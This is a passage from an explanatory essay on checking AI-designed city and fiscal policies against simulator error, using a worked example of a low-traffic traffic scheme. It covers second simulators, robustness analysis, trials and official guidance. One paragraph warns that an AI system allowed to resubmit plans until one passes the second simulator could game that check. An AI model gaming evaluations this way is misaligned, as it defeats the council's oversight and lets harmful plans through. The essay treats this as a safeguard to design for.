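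This was partly an error of extrapolation. In ordinary times a central bank can soften the effect of budget cuts by lowering interest rates, but by 2010 rates in much of Europe were already very low. A multiplier that was reasonable for earlier decades could therefore be badly wrong, much as the Lucas critique would suggest. Blanchard and Leigh added that their result didn't show whether governments should have made the cuts, which also depends on debt and the risk of losing access to lenders.

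Agent-based models can represent the firms and households that budget cuts affect. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues published such a model of Austria in "Economic forecasting with an agent-based model" (2023). It has millions of agents, covers every sector in the national accounts and takes much of its data from official statistics. The team compared it with two standard kinds of forecasting model, testing all of them on data from after the period used to fit them, and reports that it is competitive with both. One kind extrapolates from past relationships between variables such as output and inflation, while the other assumes that households and firms plan ahead.

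That is an achievement, because earlier agent-based models of whole economies had rarely done well in such comparisons. But the agents form their expectations using simple rules fitted to past data, which work well when the near future resembles the past. Unlike the simulated workers in the AI Economist, these agents don't learn new behaviour in response to each new tax. If the government announced a tax increase for next year, real people might buy things earlier to avoid it, and the rules don't include that response.

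Even an excellent record on ordinary forecasts is weak evidence that a model's multiplier is right. Suppose two models differ only in their multipliers, which are 0.5 and 1.5. In a year when the government cuts the deficit by 0.2% of GDP, their growth forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points. If both usually miss by about a point for other reasons, it would take many years to tell which is better. With a cut of 3% of GDP, the forecasts differ by 3 points. A finance ministry choosing between the models would need to test them on past budget changes as large as the one it is planning.

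## Checks that catch errors a single simulator misses

If an AI system proposes a policy unlike any tried before, a council has no comparable past case to use for a backcast. It can still use other checks, which catch different errors.

Suppose an AI system designs a low-traffic scheme, which uses planters to stop drivers cutting through a residential neighbourhood but leaves every address reachable. About 200 drivers now cut through in the busiest hour. The AI's simulator predicts that 160 of them will give up the car trip and 40 will use the boundary road, which carries 800 cars an hour. The council could check the plan in this order:

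| Step | Check | The council rejects the plan if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Residents and experts list possible harms | nobody can limit or measure a serious one |
| 2 | A second simulator tests the plan once | it adds more than 80 cars an hour to the boundary road, or over 30 seconds to the average ambulance trip |
| 3 | Analysts vary the assumptions | the plan breaks either limit under a plausible set |
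| 4 | The council publishes a forecast with a range | it wouldn't want the scheme at the bad end of the range |
| 5 | A six-month trial with a comparison area | measured harm stays above a limit for four weeks |

The checks that need the fewest resources come first, and the council sets the limits before it sees any results. A rejected plan can be revised, but it then has to start again at step 1.

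### Asking people what could go wrong

A simulator can't show a harm that it has no way to represent, so the council should ask for a list of possible harms before anyone runs a simulation. An ambulance driver, for example, might notice that a planter blocks the quickest way to a care home. The council can then add each harm to the model, arrange to measure it on the street, or state openly that nobody has estimated it.

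There is little evidence on how many harms this kind of consultation catches. Li, Grübel and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twin federation for urban mobility assessment*, held five design sessions with transport organisations and digital-twin experts for a proposed set of linked twins in Amsterdam. Their design specifies the points at which people can intervene. The design is a proof of concept, and the study didn't test whether the people consulted spot harms that the models miss.

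The council should ask people at the meeting to list possible harms rather than predict numbers, because Stockholm's transport model predicted numbers better than experts did. The list will be incomplete if the people who would suffer most, such as night-shift workers, don't attend.

### Testing the winner in a second simulator

A second simulator can expose a plan that won because of an error in the first. The tester runs the same plan with the same scoring, so any change in the score comes from the simulator. *UniLab* (2026) moved robot control rules between two physics simulators this way. The average error in the position of the robot's joints stayed within 3 mm of its original value for a dance routine and within 19 mm for a wall flip. Those rules can't have depended much on the quirks of either simulator.

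Re-testing also reduces the optimizer's curse, because only one plan is run on the second simulator. In the earlier example, each harmful plan had a 23% chance of passing a limit by luck. If the second simulator's errors are the same size as the first's but independent of them, a harmful plan that passed the first test has only a 23% chance of passing the second. If the two simulators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 46%.

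The AI system must not be able to keep submitting plans until one passes, because the second simulator would then become part of its search. If it submits five harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes the second simulator is 72%, even if errors are independent.

Economists have tested rules for setting interest rates this way. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) compared rules in four models of the economy. Complicated rules tuned closely to one model typically did poorly in the others. A simple kind of rule, which sets the change in the interest rate, did almost as well in the other three models as the best rules designed for them. This is a reason to be suspicious of an intricate AI-designed plan tested in only one simulator.

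But all four models assumed that people form rational expectations, so their agreement isn't evidence that people do. *Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* shows that a shared assumption can matter a lot, because some rules that work well in linear models, where doubling a cause doubles its effect, do very poorly in moderately nonlinear ones. Similarly, two traffic models that both leave out queues could make the same bad plan look good.

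Separate teams tend to make the same mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version then went through a million automated tests, and the results ruled out independent failures at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than expected.

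City simulators probably share more errors than those programs did, because modellers often use the same travel surveys and formulas. Suppose the second simulator predicts 60 extra cars on the boundary road, so the plan passes. Both simulators could still be wrong if they used the same survey to estimate the share of drivers who give up their trips.

### Looking for plans that hold up under many assumptions

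Robust decision making deals with that uncertainty directly. Analysts run each plan with many plausible sets of assumptions, then look for one that does tolerably well in all of them, even if another does better under the most likely set. For the low-traffic scheme, the number of extra cars on the boundary road is

$$E = B(1 - s)$$

where $B$ is the number of drivers the planters block and $s$ is the share who give up the car trip. The council could compare the full scheme with a smaller one that blocks 100 drivers:

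| Share who give up the trip | Extra cars, full scheme | Extra cars, smaller scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 20 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 |

The full scheme is better if the AI's simulator is right, because it removes twice as much traffic from the residential streets. But it exceeds the limit of 80 cars if fewer than 60% of drivers give up the trip. The smaller scheme stays within the limit in all three cases, so the council rejects the full scheme for now and continues with the smaller one.

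*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes a search for the combinations of inputs under which a policy does worse than the alternatives. Finding the 60% threshold is a simple case of this search, and the council can use the threshold to decide what to find out next. When a model has dozens of uncertain inputs, a computer has to do the search. If the simulated residents are language-model agents, the search should also vary the wording and format of their personas, as the TRAILS checklist proposes.

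The best evidence for varying a simulator's inputs comes from the UrbanSim test in Eugene-Springfield. Prediction ranges that accounted for uncertain inputs and past errors were much more reliable than ranges based only on repeated runs.

Someone still has to decide which assumptions are plausible. If the council included a case in which nobody gives up the trip, even the smaller scheme would add 100 cars and fail. Pessimistic enough assumptions would rule out any policy. The method also can't reveal a harm that the equations leave out, because every run uses the same equations.

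### Putting the forecast on record

Before the trial, the council should publish its forecast, with a range, and say which results would make it stop the trial. Otherwise officials can describe almost any result as roughly what they planned. The stopping conditions should be numerical, and a named person should have the power to act on them. Most of New York's checks were at places where the model had predicted trouble, so the council should also count traffic at some randomly chosen junctions.

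NCHRP Report 934, an American study of traffic forecasts, recommends using the errors in past forecasts to set a realistic range, then checking whether traffic at either end of it would change the decision. If neither would, the forecast is good enough for that decision, even if the range is wide.

The report also recommends archiving each forecast when it is made, at one of three levels of detail. Bronze covers the forecast, the later traffic count and basic facts about the project. Silver adds the assumptions. Gold keeps everything needed to run the model again. The researchers could rerun the models, some of them at least 15 years old, for three of their six detailed cases, and they learned the most from those cases about why forecasts had failed.

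When a council introduces a policy one neighbourhood at a time, an archive of past decisions can reveal a bias before the policy reaches later neighbourhoods, though too late to protect the first. The archive is useful only if nobody alters its records afterwards. *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) proposes a "decision receipt", a record of who made a decision, on what evidence and with what uncertainty. If a city later finds an error in a drainage map, it corrects the map but keeps the faulty version that officials used.

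### A trial with a comparison area

A trial is the first check that involves real drivers, so it can catch a wrong assumption that every simulator shares. The comparison area shows what would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect on the boundary road is

$$E = T_1 - T_0 \times \frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

where $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the traffic on the boundary road before and during the trial, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the same figures for a similar road elsewhere. Suppose traffic on the boundary road rises from 800 to 850 cars an hour, while traffic on the comparison road rises from 700 to 714. Without the scheme, the boundary road would have carried about 816 cars, so the scheme added 34. Of the 100 drivers it blocked, 66 gave up the trip.

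The full scheme would then add about 68 cars, which is within the limit. But if the estimate of 34 could be off by 20 in either direction, the full scheme might add from 28 to 108 cars, and the council would have to count for longer before expanding.

The comparison road has to be far enough away that displaced drivers don't use it, or the trial will understate the harm. The scheme also has to stay the same long enough for its effects to be measured. Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes ‘significantly revised’ Magenta Book* reports that the UK government's new evaluation guidance moves towards "learning how to improve in real-time". That is a sensible aim, but a council that moves the planters every fortnight won't know which layout caused the results.

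Stockholm's congestion charge shows how convincing a reversible trial can be, but few policies are so easy to switch on and off.

A common objection to small trials is that they miss slow or city-wide effects. Suppose the boundary road runs past four neighbourhoods and can handle 900 cars an hour. It already carries 816, and each neighbourhood that adopts the scheme adds 34. With one scheme the road carries 850 cars an hour, which is within its capacity. With four it has to carry 952, so the queue grows by 52 cars every hour. A trial in one neighbourhood would have measured the drivers' reactions correctly and still missed the traffic jam. A six-month trial would also be too short to show whether house prices rise or a row of shops slowly closes.

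Burzacchi and Pistore point out that no one can evaluate a policy from its results until someone introduces it. Simulation is therefore the only way to test in advance for effects that no small trial can show. That is a good reason to run a simulation, but it doesn't make the simulation more accurate.

For city-wide effects, the trial and the simulator work well together. The trial measures how many drivers give up their trips, and the simulator uses that figure to work out what happens when four schemes share a road. For slow effects there is no such measurement, so the simulation has to rely on assumptions about the distant future. The council can limit the damage from wrong assumptions by expanding in stages and choosing measures it can undo. A rezoning that allows towers is much harder to undo than a set of planters, so it should do tolerably well under a much wider range of assumptions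 before the council approves it.

### Updating the model from live data

A scheme that survives its trial may last for years, during which the city will change and the model will go out of date. Li and colleagues complain that transport models usually stay much the same after calibration, even when planners use them again and again. Data assimilation corrects this by combining the model's estimate with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. In its simplest form, the Kalman filter, the new estimate is

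$$x_{new} = x + \frac{P}{P + R}(z - x)$$

where $x$ is the model's estimate, $z$ is the observation, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of their errors. If the model puts 900 cars an hour on a road with a standard deviation of 40, and a sensor counts 860 with a standard deviation of 20, the weight on the observation is 1,600/2,000, or 0.8, and the new estimate is 868. For large systems such as the weather, *Digital Twin AI* (2026) describes the usual choice as an ensemble version, which runs many copies of the model and can lose accuracy when a system has very many variables.

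Simulated people make this much harder. Tipuric and colleagues explain that the number of copies an agent-based model needs can grow exponentially with the number of agents. A sensor also counts cars without showing which simulated resident is in each one. *Data Assimilation for Robust UQ Within Agent-Based Simulation on HPC Systems* (2025) makes the problem more manageable for an epidemic model by using a small set of runs, each covering a few days to a week. For now, Tipuric and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of regularly updating the model's parameters without adjusting its simulated people.

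Data assimilation catches drift, such as traffic growing because a school has opened. It can't reveal how drivers will react to an untried scheme, and its corrections can hide the model's mistakes. The council should therefore keep an untouched copy of the original model and use that copy to judge the forecast. Updating the model can also introduce new errors. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) recommends treating a simulator as new after further training and retesting control rules in it.

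Tipuric and colleagues designed a digital twin for Newcastle that simulates hourly energy use in about 97,300 homes. They calibrated it with smart-meter data from about 13,000 British homes and held back official energy statistics for validation. Across neighbourhoods in Newcastle and four other English cities, the correlation between simulated and official energy use was between 0.90 and 0.97. The model understated total use by 10% to 18%, but once the team corrected for each city's overall error, neighbourhood figures were typically within 5% to 7% of the official ones.

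That is good evidence that the twin can identify where energy use is high. It is much weaker evidence about a heat-pump policy, because the user enters the share of eligible homes that will get a heat pump. The twin can estimate how energy use would change if 30% of those homes got one, but not whether a grant would persuade 30% of owners to install one. It also has no live data yet, and Tipuric and colleagues call it a demonstrator rather than a full digital twin. They want future versions to warn users when the data or the model are outside the conditions they were built for, which would be especially useful for an untried policy.

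### What official guidance asks for

The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) calls for two checks besides validation. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the results could be and why. Newcastle's team verified its program by changing one parameter by 10% and confirming that the total changed as the equations predict, to within 0.2 percentage points. A program can pass that test even if its equations describe people inaccurately.

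The National Academies want all three checks to continue throughout a twin's life, since the city, the sensors, the model and the questions people ask of it all change. They also want each prediction to come with a level of confidence, and they recommend that US federal agencies build these checks into new digital-twin programmes. They say more research is needed on validation under conditions beyond the existing data. A city testing its first toll faces such conditions, so the report gives it a goal but no method for reaching it.

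*The AQuA Book* (2025), by the UK's Government Analysis Function, gives more practical guidance for all analysis that government uses in decisions. It distinguishes what analysts "shall" do from what they "should" do. Someone independent of the analyst shall check every piece of analysis, with more effort where an error would do more harm or the method is new. Analysts should log their assumptions, recording who made each one, why, and how much it matters. They should also arrange regular reviews or set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the model.

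The book usually treats AI models as black boxes, whose workings are hard to inspect. For these it relies more on experts to validate the results, and it suggests automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. Departments should also publish a list of their most important models at least once a year, but they may leave out a model if knowing about it might change people's behaviour. A council worried that publishing a traffic forecast might have this effect could give a dated copy to an outside auditor and publish it after the trial.

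These rules catch ordinary mistakes and clarify who is responsible, but they depend on people noticing the problem. The Government Analysis Function describes an error in England's school funding figures for 2024–25 that the Department for Education's quality checks missed. An independent checker can also miss a wrong assumption that everyone in the field shares. For the low-traffic scheme, the checker should therefore ask where the 80% figure for drivers giving up their trips came from, and whether the second simulator used the same source.
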